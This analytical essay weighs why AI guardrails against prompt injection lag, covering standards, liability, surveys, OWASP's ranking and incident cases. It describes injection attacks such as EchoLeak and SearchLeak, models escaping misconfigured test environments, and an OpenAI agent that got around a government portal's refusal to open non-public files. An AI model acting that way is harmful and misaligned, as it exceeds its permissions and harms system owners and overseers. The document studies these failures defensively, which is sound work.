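Legislators cited the late standards as one reason for the new dates. The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to delays in the standards and in national arrangements for supervising AI systems and assessing their conformity. Recital 40, available in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, explains the new dates by the late arrival of standards, specifications and guidance and by delays in setting up national authorities, without ranking these causes.

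Cooley considers late standards the primary reason for the delay for stand-alone systems, and the law's history supports this. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Commission originally proposed starting the duties only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. The duties would then have applied within six or twelve months, depending on the type of system. Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates, so the duties will now apply even if the standards are late again. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* reports that the EU's data protection bodies had warned against making the core duties depend too heavily on when standards arrived.

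Late standards were therefore probably the main cause of the delay for stand-alone systems, but nobody can tell how much of it would have happened anyway because national authorities were not ready. This is good evidence that missing standards can delay a law, but weaker evidence that they delay guardrails, because a company could restrict its system's permissions in 2026 without waiting for an agreed way to prove compliance. The new dates also probably make little difference to an ordinary email assistant, which is unlike any of the high-risk uses that Cooley lists.

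### One requirement applied to the email assistant

Missing standards are the bottleneck only if builders don't know what to do, could learn it from a standard, and would then do it. ETSI's provision on permissions is a suitable test because it addresses the email assistant's main weakness. It requires developers and operators to ensure that an AI system's permissions on other systems "are only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed".

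Many builders already know the principle of least privilege, which is much older than language models. The NCSC, Meta and OpenAI have all published advice on restricting what AI systems can do, so a security engineer who looked for guidance on the assistant would find plenty. But a small firm that switches on an assistant in its office software may not look, and its owner may not realise that the assistant can read a stranger's email and the payroll file in the same session. Ignorance could therefore plausibly explain ordinary customers' mistakes, but it doesn't convincingly explain specialists' failures.

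Suppose two engineers then learn about the provision and apply it. The first decides that the assistant's function is to help employees with anything in their mail or files, so it needs to read whatever they can read and to send messages. In the risk assessment, this engineer describes injection as possible but unlikely. The second decides that the assistant's function is to answer clients' questions about current projects, so it can open only the project folders and write only to known clients.

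The outsider's attack could work against the first assistant but not the second, which could not open the payroll file or write to the outsider. Yet both engineers can claim to have followed the provision, because the required permissions depend on the assistant's functionality, which each engineer defined. ETSI also lets operators consider the cost of a control and their own tolerance for risk, so an auditor would find it hard to reject the first design.

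A stricter rule is easy to write. It could require the software, once the assistant has read text from outside the company, to refuse to send anything to an address that no person has approved. An auditor could check this directly, and the two engineers would have much less room to interpret it differently. However, the rule would also stop the assistant from answering a new customer without a person's approval, and it would make no sense for an AI system that reads X-rays. The provision is presumably so general because ETSI's baseline covers every kind of AI system. ETSI's separate guide, TR 104 128, gives implementation examples, but conformance doesn't require following it. A standard for email agents could be more precise, and so could NIST's proposed single-agent overlay.

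### Evidence from older security standards

Builders who know what a standard requires may still not do it. Older security standards offer some evidence on this, particularly Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme based on five groups of basic controls. Organisations assess themselves for the ordinary certificate, while independent testers check a sample of their systems for Cyber Essentials Plus.

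Just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, about a decade after the scheme began, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. That was less than 1 per cent of the more than five million that were eligible. Some others use the guidance without getting certified, so the number of certificates understates the scheme's influence.

DSIT, the government department responsible for the scheme, commissioned the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024). Consultants surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one, and interviewed 33 from the first group. The most common main reason for getting certified, given by 35 per cent, was that government contracts required it. A third of the contracts these organisations had signed in the previous year required a certificate. Customers who insisted on certification therefore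 seem to have increased take-up more than publishing the standard did.

The survey is also relevant to the problem of buyers who cannot tell good products from bad. Among organisations that had used the scheme, 61 per cent said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier, compared with 23 per cent of those that had never been certified. But a certificate is a useful signal only if certified organisations are more secure.

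#### Insurance claims and selection

Insurance data seem to show that certification has a large effect. The NCSC's 2023 annual review, which DSIT cites, reports that certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer cyber insurance claims than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. The NCSC later gave a figure of 92 per cent, which came from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. Insurance claims are better evidence than opinions, but organisations choose whether to get certified, and careful ones may be more likely to do so.

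A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1 per cent of careful organisations and 10 per cent of careless ones make a claim each year, and certification itself changes nothing. If 90 per cent of certified organisations are careful but only 10 per cent of the others are, the claim rates would be

certified: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

uncertified: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%.

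Certified organisations would then make 79 per cent fewer claims even though the scheme had no effect. The real effect is probably greater than zero, but raw comparisons of claims cannot show how large it is. Attitudes do seem to differ, since organisations that had used the scheme rated their concern about attacks at 5.8 on a scale of 0 to 10, compared with 3.7 for the others. Certification may have caused some of that concern, because DSIT's interviewees said it had made them aware of weaknesses. The interviewees also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without getting certified, although DSIT warns that they may have been overconfident.

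Testing the controls themselves avoids the selection problem. DSIT cites a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues in which the controls mitigated 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet. All of these vulnerabilities stayed open without the controls. This supports the list of controls, but it doesn't show how many certified organisations keep them working. Among organisations that had used the scheme, 8 per cent said they had noticed fewer incidents since using it to manage risks from suppliers, while 57 per cent said it was too difficult to judge.

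The type of standard matters too. DSIT's comparison survey included 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001 but not to Cyber Essentials, and 42 per cent of them said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an organisation can have a certified process for managing risk and still lack some basic protections.

#### A standard that companies cannot decline

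Card companies require businesses that handle card numbers to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) as a condition of accepting cards. Careless businesses can't easily opt out, so the selection problem seen in the insurance data should be smaller here.

However, finding that breached shops were not compliant doesn't show that compliance would have protected them. Investigators examine a shop closely after a breach and may well find that it had failed to meet some requirement, but shops without a breach rarely get the same scrutiny and may have similar failings. A company can also pass its assessment and still suffer a very large breach. The American retailer Target said it had passed in September 2013, about two months before attackers began stealing some 40 million card numbers from it.

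Both standards could draw on controls that engineers already knew worked against many common attacks, an advantage AI security lacks. If a law or contract made an AI security standard compulsory, companies might adopt it widely, but it might still contain no requirement that reliably stopped prompt injection.

### Known practice and ageing requirements

Critics object that a standard can only record what practitioners already know how to do. The origins of ETSI's AI cyber security standard support this objection, since techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to earlier British and American guidelines and a British code of practice. If no researcher knows how to make a model ignore every hostile instruction, a committee cannot specify how to do it. ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls applied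 to them.

A standard that records known practice can still prevent a lot of harm when few companies follow that practice, as in the earlier worked example. A test standard can also be useful before anyone has a remedy. It could require vendors to report what the attacker knew, how many attempts the attacker made, and how many harmless inputs the guardrail blocked, so buyers would learn more about the products even if none improved.

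Critics also complain that requirements go out of date. Work on the European cybersecurity draft began in November 2024, and the public draft appeared 18 months later. CaMeL, EchoLeak and Meta's rule of two all appeared in between. NIST's advice to keep updating guardrails after launch is hard to reconcile with documents that take this long to write. An old test could even do harm if vendors designed products to pass it and stopped looking for new attacks.

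Standards bodies can work faster, but several members of the European technical committee warned that the shortened procedure could undermine consensus, CMS reports. Suppliers who did not agree to a standard may have less reason to follow it.

Requirements that state an aim go out of date more slowly. ETSI's provision on permissions would have made sense for software in the 1970s and will probably suit the next generation of agents. The EU took this approach in 2026 when it banned AI systems that lack adequate safeguards against generating intimate images of people without their consent. Recital 12 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* describes safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. The legal test can therefore become stricter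 as safeguards improve, but developers cannot know in advance exactly what will satisfy it. The same vagueness allowed the two engineers to give their assistants such different permissions.

A standard may be able to set a lasting aim and leave out the details that change quickly. It could require every agent to check its tool calls against a policy that the company keeps in a separate file. After a new attack, the security team could remove a recipient or block a combination of tools the same day, without waiting for a new edition of the standard. The specifications from Microsoft and OWASP would support this arrangement.

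### Which missing standards could limit guardrails

The case for standards as the bottleneck is weakest for general lists of controls. ETSI's baseline has been available since April 2025, and much of what it requires was already familiar. Nobody seems to have compared breach rates at similar companies with and without it, so a large benefit can't be ruled out. But low participation in Cyber Essentials suggests that many companies will ignore a list until a customer or regulator insists on it.

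Missing interfaces make every policy more expensive to apply, so they could matter more for a large company with agents from several suppliers. Even there, one supplier's finished tool might solve the problem before the industry agrees on a standard.

If a missing standard is the bottleneck, it is most plausibly a common test method. Without one, buyers have trouble rewarding vendors for better guardrails and can require little more in contracts than evidence that some testing took place. The method would have to set what the attacker knows and how many attempts are allowed, while leaving testers free to invent attacks. Writing it should cost much less than securing thousands of deployments, but its value depends on whether buyers use the results.

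A government could raise adoption without waiting for a new document by requiring ETSI's standard in its own contracts for AI systems, as Britain did with Cyber Essentials. It would also have to specify which permissions it would accept or set a test for suppliers to pass. Otherwise, both engineers' assistants would qualify.

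## Whether organisations are the bottleneck

In many companies, nobody reads the relevant provision or thinks about what their AI assistant can open, as the two engineers who disagreed about permissions did. People who think organisations are the bottleneck argue that engineers already know adequate, affordable controls, but many companies running AI systems don't use them. On this view, getting companies to use these controls would prevent more harm than a better filter, framework or standard. They say companies don't use them because it is unclear who is responsible, staff lack the skills, work is rushed, and the company paying for a control may not suffer most of the harm it prevents.

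Some controls are known and fairly cheap. For example, Help Net Security describes advice from Amazon and SANS to check an assistant's searches with the access system a company already uses for its staff. A company that has decided who may open the payroll file doesn't have to decide again for the assistant. Someone still has to connect the assistant to the access system and check that the original decision was sensible.

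### Who is responsible for the email assistant

A model developer trains the model, an application builder turns it into an email assistant, and a deploying firm switches it on for its staff. One company may do more than one of these jobs, but often three different companies do them.

| Party | What it can change | What it usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How readily the model follows instructions in an email | Which files and tools the assistant will have |
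| Application builder | The tools, their default settings, and whether answers can load outside images | Which of a customer's files are sensitive |
| Deploying firm | Which files the assistant can open and whether it reads outside email | How often the model obeys an injection |

Suppose the outsider's email leads to a leak of the payroll file. The developer can say it told builders to expect injections. The builder can say that customers set the permissions. The firm can say it bought a well-known product and kept the default settings. All of this may be true, but any of the three could have prevented the leak.

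One party's precautions can also discourage another's. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* describes a model by Kunreuther and Heal in which an airline may decide not to screen luggage from carriers it believes to be careful. Many software buyers seem to behave like that airline. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, found that 38 per cent did not treat security as a major concern when buying software because they bought from established companies. Only 15 per cent reviewed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers. Trusting an established supplier is reasonable for the quality of a filter, which a small firm can't judge anyway, but not for permissions, because the supplier doesn't know which files matter.

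Responsibility is also split inside the firm. For example, the IT department switches on the AI assistant, the personnel department owns the payroll file, and a lawyer writes the AI policy. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* reports that, in IBM's 2026 study of organisations that had suffered data breaches, only 19 per cent said they coordinated AI governance with security. Respondents could choose several answers, so some of the others may coordinate the two without having selected that option.

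Sometimes nobody responsible for security knows that the assistant exists, so written policies and better products don't help. An employee can connect an unapproved assistant to a work mailbox in a few minutes, a practice known as shadow AI. According to Emerging Europe, 43 per cent of the organisations in the 2026 study reported security incidents involving shadow AI, up from 20 per cent a year earlier, and 29 per cent regularly audited for it.

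### Who bears the loss

*Why Information Security is Hard*, by the computer scientist Ross Anderson, gives the classic account of why companies neglect security they could afford. It compares how countries handled disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security.

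These countries also differed in other ways, but a shortage of money can't explain the result, because the banks with more fraud spent more. Anderson concludes that problems are likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails.

An invented case shows how this can stop a firm from buying a good control. Suppose a control for the email assistant costs £30,000 a year and prevents an expected loss of £100,000. The firm would bear £20,000 of that loss, in repairs and lost business. Its clients and staff, whose information would leak, would bear the other £80,000. In thousands of pounds, the net benefits are

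for the firm: 20 − 30 = −10

for everyone together: 100 − 30 = 70.

The firm doesn't buy the control. Economists call the £80,000 an external cost because it falls on people who have no part in the decision. Anderson and Moore compare it to air pollution. The manager understands the risk perfectly, so neither training nor a more accurate test would change the decision.

The firm would buy the control if a law or contract made it bear more than £30,000 of the loss, or if a supplier offered the same control for less than £20,000. Tooling and incentives are therefore partly interchangeable, so a firm's failure to buy a control doesn't by itself show which of the two to work on.

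Anderson and Moore report that legal theorists think liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. For the email assistant, who that is depends on the setting. The builder can best manage the defaults, because one change reaches every customer, while only the firm can decide who needs the payroll file. A law that put all the liability on the firm would give the builder little reason to ship safer defaults, unless customers demanded them.

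Even a firm that bore the whole loss from a security failure wouldn't buy every control. Anderson and Moore cite a model by Gordon and Loeb in which a firm may do best to spend only a small fraction of its expected loss on security. The firm may also do best to leave its most vulnerable assets unprotected if protecting them costs too much. A low security budget is therefore weak evidence of neglect.

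Most British businesses have lost little from attacks so far. In DSIT's survey, the median business that had suffered a breach or attack put the cost of its most disruptive one at £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. Most of these attacks were phishing, in which attackers send fraudulent messages, and the figures cover only what the business thought it had lost itself. An owner with that experience has little financial reason to pay for a control that mainly protects clients.

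### Skills and haste

The person in charge of security at a small company is rarely a specialist. For its survey, DSIT asked to speak to whoever had most responsibility for security. In businesses with fewer than ten staff, only 3 per cent of them worked in an IT role, and most of the rest were owners, chief executives or other senior managers. In small businesses with ten or more staff, the most common job was general office manager, at 26 per cent.

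An office manager can switch off Copilot's use of external email after reading a page of instructions, but writing a policy for tool calls, or a function that labels each tool's output, takes a programmer. Some firms can buy this skill from an outside security provider, which 64 per cent of small businesses had, but only if the provider also knows about AI systems.

There is little direct evidence of a skills shortage in securing AI. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 54 per cent of organisations named insufficient knowledge or skills as an obstacle to using AI to defend against attacks, which is a different job from protecting an AI assistant.

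Rushing a product to market can be a sensible business decision. Anderson explains that software markets often reward the first vendor to arrive, because a product becomes more valuable as more people use it and is then expensive for customers to leave. A vendor in such a market has good reason to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". It also needs other companies to build on its product, and strict security makes their work harder. A company building an email assistant is in a similar position if it wants hundreds of other products to connect to the assistant.

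Firms may rush to deploy AI for their own reasons. IBM's 2025 report, quoted in American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*, blames "do-it-now AI adoption" for companies skipping security and governance. Some controls also take time. Amazon and SANS advise collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the rules that detect unusual behaviour, and the agent is already working during that period.

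### What the surveys measured

The 97 per cent figure for missing AI access controls comes from IBM (2025), which studied 600 organisations that had data breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. The figure covers only the 13 per cent that had breaches of AI models or applications, or about 78 organisations. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study, and IBM, which sells access control products, sponsored and analysed it.

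As with breached shops that broke the card-security rules, this doesn't show that the missing controls caused the breaches, because organisations without a breach may lack them just as often. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have an AI breach in a year, and 97 of the 100 lack access controls. What follows depends on the other 900:

| Share of unbreached companies lacking controls | Breach rate without controls | Breach rate with controls |
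|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.7% | 0.7% |
| 97% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8% | 25% |

In the first row, companies without controls have breaches about 27 times as often as companies with them. In the second, the controls make no difference. In the last, companies with controls have breaches more often, which could happen if only the most heavily attacked companies installed them. The 97 per cent is the same in every row. IBM studied only organisations that had suffered a breach of some kind, so we can't tell from its study which row is closest to the truth.

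The 2026 edition comes a little closer to a comparison. IBM (2026) covered 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Emerging Europe reports that 21 per cent had a security incident involving an AI model or application, that 92 per cent of those lacked proper AI access controls, and that 40 per cent of all 602 applied access controls to AI models and data. From these figures, about 10 of the 126 organisations with an AI incident (8 per cent) had the controls, compared with about 231 of the other 476 (49 per cent).

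This gap would appear if access controls prevented AI incidents, but it has other possible explanations. The two percentages may come from differently worded questions. People who have just had a breach are likely to decide their controls were not "proper", whatever those controls were. Organisations with good access controls probably also do other things well. Every organisation in the sample had suffered some breach, so the 49 per cent may not hold for companies in general.

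Emerging Europe adds that Ponemon did not draw a random sample, and that the researchers thought the sample favoured organisations with mature security programmes. The report still found that several controls were less widely used than a year earlier. The share of organisations requiring strict approval before deploying AI fell from 45 to 38 per cent, and the share training staff on AI risks fell from 36 to 30 per cent. The share testing by simulated attack rose from 22 to 25 per cent. Different organisations answered each year, so these changes don't show that any organisation gave up a control.

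IBM's list of causes gives the organisational explanation some support, because security teams were dealing with the two most common ones long before they had language models to protect. One was compromised plug-ins, applications or connections between programs, and the other was badly configured cloud services, at 27 per cent each.

The World Economic Forum asked whether organisations had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them", and the share answering yes rose from 37 per cent in 2025 to 64 per cent in 2026. *Companies strengthen cyber defences* (AB magazine, 2026) reports a sample of 804 executives, academics, and civil-society and public-sector security leaders from 92 countries. The Forum wrote the report with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services. Of the 64 per cent, 24 percentage points came from organisations that assess a tool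 only once. An organisation could also answer yes and still deploy an assistant that its assessment found had too much access.

DSIT's survey has the best sample, because it was designed to represent all British businesses. About 31 per cent were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24 per cent of that group had practices or processes to manage its security risks. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a third of the group had no plans for any. The share is probably higher than 24 per cent among businesses already using AI, because the group includes some that are only considering it and have nothing to secure yet.

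An earlier DSIT survey had a more favourable result. IFF Research's *AI cyber security project showcase* (2025) reports that 47 per cent of businesses using or planning to use AI had no security practices specifically for it. That survey covered selected sectors, so the difference between the two results doesn't show a decline. The surveys show that many organisations lack basic controls for AI, and that larger ones are more likely to have them. None of the surveys measured how many attacks those controls would have stopped.

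### How Anthropic moved its staff

If priorities hold guardrails back, a company that changes its priorities should be able to improve its guardrails fairly quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a change. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet set criteria before it could go back to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

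Much of the security work at Anthropic was standard practice. The company cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, blocked outbound traffic from computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity. It could have done these things earlier, and did them once it assigned people to the work.

The reorganisation came before the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, in which its models got into real computer systems from an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment. Anthropic says the April effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Moving 150 engineers did not help because responsibility for the test was split between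 two organisations: Anthropic supplied the model with its cyber safeguards off, and the evaluator ran the environment.

After July, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations until it had new measures in place. It built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment before the tool call runs, and moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. It also asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to cut off internet access by default, check the isolation before each evaluation and monitor the model in real time. Higher-risk training environments stopped for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August.

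This is good evidence that a rich AI developer can shift staff and priorities within weeks. It is weaker evidence about whether doing so reduces harm, because the account comes from Anthropic itself and does not compare incidents before and after. More staff may also not solve some of the remaining problems. For example, Anthropic later wrote that finding a model's most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

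The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic knew about the classifiers because it had designed them, and their quality can't explain the gap because they weren't running on these conversations. A company can have an excellent guardrail and still fail to check that it covers all the traffic it should.

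### Whether companies are right to hold back

Those who see tools or the technology as the main limit can argue that companies may have good reason to leave out the controls now available. CaMeL's policy checks roughly halved the number of tasks an agent completed, and people who approve actions all day stop reading the requests.

The invented case shows when that is so. Suppose the control costs £30,000 and also prevents useful work worth *U* thousand pounds a year. The firm won't buy it at any value of *U*, because it gains only £20,000. Everyone together still benefits as long as

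30 + *U* < 100,

so if *U* is below 70, the obstacle is who bears the loss. Above 70, the control isn't worth having even when clients and staff count, and only a better control would help. A policy that stops half of an assistant's work could easily be above 70 for a firm that relies on it. Withholding the send tool while the assistant summarises mail costs almost nothing, and neither does removing access to files that an employee never opens. The objection therefore succeeds against strict policies and fails against the simplest limits on access.

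Older controls that are known to work help test whether organisations are the bottleneck. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, when someone logs in. It works on ordinary equipment, and many services include it free. DSIT found that 90 per cent of large businesses required it for at least some of their systems, but only 47 per cent of all businesses did. The gap suggests that many organisations would also leave out a good AI control, at least until a supplier, customer or insurer insisted on it. However, some very small firms may have little worth protecting, and the extra login step is a nuisance.

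AI security providers also blame their customers. For DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), consultants surveyed 50 providers between November 2025 and January 2026. Those who had seen little interest from clients mostly said that clients didn't see security as a priority, underestimated the risk, or thought their existing measures were enough. Few providers answered this question, and sellers are unlikely to blame weak demand on their own products. When asked what would help them expand their services, 70 per cent of the providers named more demand from clients and 51 per cent named legislation.

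Microsoft's default quarantine of suspected injections could also help test this objection, if Microsoft counted how many customers turned it off. If many administrators turned it off and complained about lost mail, the control would be too disruptive. If nearly all left it on and rarely had to release a harmless message, its earlier absence would have had more to do with a lack of attention than with poor quality. Microsoft would then have fixed the problem without customers having to learn about prompt injection, though it can't do the same for a payroll file that a customer has shared with the whole company.

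## What incidents and experiments can show about causes

Microsoft's quarantine would give evidence about one control from one supplier. To compare the five explanations across many companies, researchers need either records of incidents or experiments that change one factor while holding the others constant. Thousands of such records now exist, but nobody seems to have run most of the experiments.

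### Votes and incidents in OWASP's 2026 ranking

OWASP, the community that took over the Agent Control Standard, also ranks the ten most serious security risks in applications that use language models. Practitioners' votes alone decided earlier editions. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) also drew on a collection of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 to sort them by type of risk. Votes still counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

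| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Votes and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs) | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Unbounded consumption (runaway computing costs) | 10 | 6 | Rose mainly on votes |
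| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |

Some invented scores out of 100 show how much depends on the weights. If prompt injection got 95 from voters and 10 from the incident record, and misinformation got 30 and 90, the totals would be

prompt injection: 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 10 = 73.75

misinformation: 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 90 = 45.

With equal weights, the totals would be 52.5 and 60, and misinformation would rank higher. Prompt injection's first place therefore mostly reflects what practitioners believe. Some sponsors of the OWASP GenAI Security Project sell AI security products, although nothing suggests that they influenced the vote.

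The gap on misinformation matters less for security guardrails. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a blog post by a software security vendor, points out that these failures happen without an attacker, when a person or another program relies on a model's wrong output. The post calls them the most expensive failures, but the OWASP passage quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) is about how often they happen.

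Agreement on excessive agency gives some support to guardrails that limit actions. OWASP's main advice is to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that tight limits would stop an agent from finding and repairing its own security gaps. He prefers systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. That approach could work for mistakes a company can reverse, but not for leaks, such as a payroll file sent to a stranger.

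### Why the count of injections is so low

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to strong defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the report: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti, which sells security testing, also concludes that low counts mean the defences are working.

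That may be true of companies with experienced security teams. But in DSIT's survey, only a minority of the British businesses using or considering AI managed its security risks at all. If strong defences were the main reason for the low count, there should be many clean exploits at companies without them. The explanation is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can interpret a low count as successful defence and a high count as high risk.

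Companies may also fail to detect injections, especially if they don't log tool calls.

Some incidents that companies notice never reach a public record. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products that many customers share. If someone tricks an assistant that a company built for its own staff, these databases probably won't list the incident, and the company may have no duty to disclose it.

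The low incident count may also reflect early adoption, since attackers gain little from injections while few assistants can reach anything valuable. If so, incidents will increase as companies connect more agents to their mail and files, even if guardrails stay as good as they are now.

Classification can also hide injections. OWASP published a separate report on agent security in June 2026, two months before the ranking. Help Net Security's article on it, *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), appears to contradict the ranking's incident data, perhaps partly because the two reports cover different systems. Of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracked for the June report, 28 were coding agents, which read outside text and run commands.

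Labelling may explain more of the difference. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, fits at least four of OWASP's ten categories. It began with a prompt injection and could disclose sensitive information. Copilot had more access than the task needed, which is excessive agency. The flaw also fits improper output handling, which according to Invicti now covers software that automatically loads outside content named in an answer. A classifier that had to choose one label could leave EchoLeak out of the injection count.

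### Google's search of the public web

Researchers can search for attacks directly instead of relying on victims' reports. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search of Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover 2 to 3 billion web pages. Google first looked for phrases common in prompt injections. It then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each match and whether the text fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results.

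Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it. The real injections included pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and instructions telling AI agents to stay away. Google found a small number that tried to steal data and several that tried to delete files. It thought the attempts to delete files were unlikely to work, and saw few signs of the more advanced techniques researchers published in 2025.

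Malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish totals, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Some of the change could also come from differences in snapshot size, unless Google adjusted for them.

Google's search excludes most social media and all private email, and it could miss unusual wording. Even so, it weakens the argument that good defences explain the low incident count. If attackers had been trying hard and failing, Google should have found many serious attempts on public pages. Google suggests that attackers judged these attacks not worth the effort, since they seemed difficult and the hijacked systems often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. It expects more attacks as agents become more capable. An attacker who wants one company's files would probably send an email instead, and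 the search doesn't measure how many people do that.

### Five cases and two readers

A researcher can't identify causes from incident totals, and has to examine individual incidents and ask which change would have prevented each one. An incident suggests a failure to apply a control if engineers already had it, and a limit of the technology if nobody had invented it yet.

In the EchoLeak incident (2025), Copilot's guardrails left open a route for data to leave, which a complete ban on loading outside content in answers would have closed. One reader might blame Microsoft's choice of settings, because such a ban requires no advance in AI. Another might blame the technology, because the guardrails would not have been needed if the model had ignored a stranger's instructions.

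**SearchLeak (June 2026).** The security company Varonis found three weaknesses in Copilot's search feature for businesses. According to The Next Web, an attacker could combine them to steal emails and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) attributes the problem to prompt injection combined with web security flaws. Microsoft has fixed the problem. Removing either the prompt injection weakness or the web flaws would have stopped the attack, so a reader could blame the model or ordinary web engineering.

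Official assessors disagreed about how severe the flaw was, a much simpler question than what caused it. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10, partly because the victim had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 and judged that the attack needed no user interaction. Microsoft also rated the flaw "critical" on its own scale, although 6.5 counts as medium on the common CVSS scale.

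**Anthropic's evaluations (2026).** Anthropic's models would not have got into real organisations' computers if the evaluator's misconfigured test environment had been cut off from the internet, which engineers have known how to do for decades. The incident could therefore be blamed on the developer and the evaluator for not checking the environment. It could also be blamed on a missing standard, since there was no agreed document specifying which of them had to check. Anthropic later demanded that all such evaluators block internet access by default, which does roughly what a standard would do.

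**Google's evaluation (May 2026).** A Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, says a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. It calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April. Isolation would have prevented this case too. Explaining why it was missing would require knowing who ran the environment and what they had agreed.

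**The Medicare portal (June 2026).** On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for figures on Australian spending on medicines visited a government portal with statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal refused some of the agent's requests, and that the agent then got around the block and opened non-public files. OpenAI said these included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

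The Australian government has ordered an investigation, which will also examine why government systems did not detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August. The company told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in a message to a general inbox. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes further delays in Canberra. A count of incidents made in July would have missed this one, even though it involved a national government and one of the world's best-known AI companies.

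Different readers could blame OpenAI for running an agent with nothing to stop it from working around a refusal, the owner of a dated portal for its failed access controls, or the technology because the model did not treat the refusal as final.

| Case | One reader's cause | Another reader's cause |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Technology: the model could not reliably ignore a stranger's text | Organisation: the supplier had not applied a stricter ban on outside content |
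| SearchLeak | Technology: an injection started the chain | Organisation: ordinary web flaws completed it |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Organisation: nobody checked the isolation | Standards: no agreed rule gave either party the job |
| Google's evaluation | Organisation: isolation was missing | Technology: the model went beyond its test |
| Medicare portal | Tooling: nothing outside the model blocked the action | Organisation: the portal's owner relied on an old system |

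A strict reader might exclude the last three cases because nobody was attacking the AI systems, although for the portal, the agent was the attacker.

Researchers can measure how far readers differ. Two people code the same incidents separately, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa compares their agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

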